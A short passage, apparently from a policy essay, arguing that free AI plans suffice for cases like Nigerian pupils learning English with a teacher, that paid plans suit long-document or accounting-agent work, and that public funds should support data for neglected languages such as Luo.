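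The objection is strongest where a free plan is already good enough. The Nigerian pupils improved their English with Microsoft's free Copilot, using school computers and guided by a teacher. A paid plan would not have replaced the computers or the teacher. A paid plan makes more sense for a nursing college whose students must work through long documents, or for a group of small businesses that want agents to keep their accounts, because free plans are weakest at such tasks.

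Support for neglected languages needs separate spending. Public funds can pay for recordings, translations and tests in languages that companies neglect, and developers can use these materials with any model. Luo speakers, for example, could then benefit without the government choosing a vendor, though they would still need phones.
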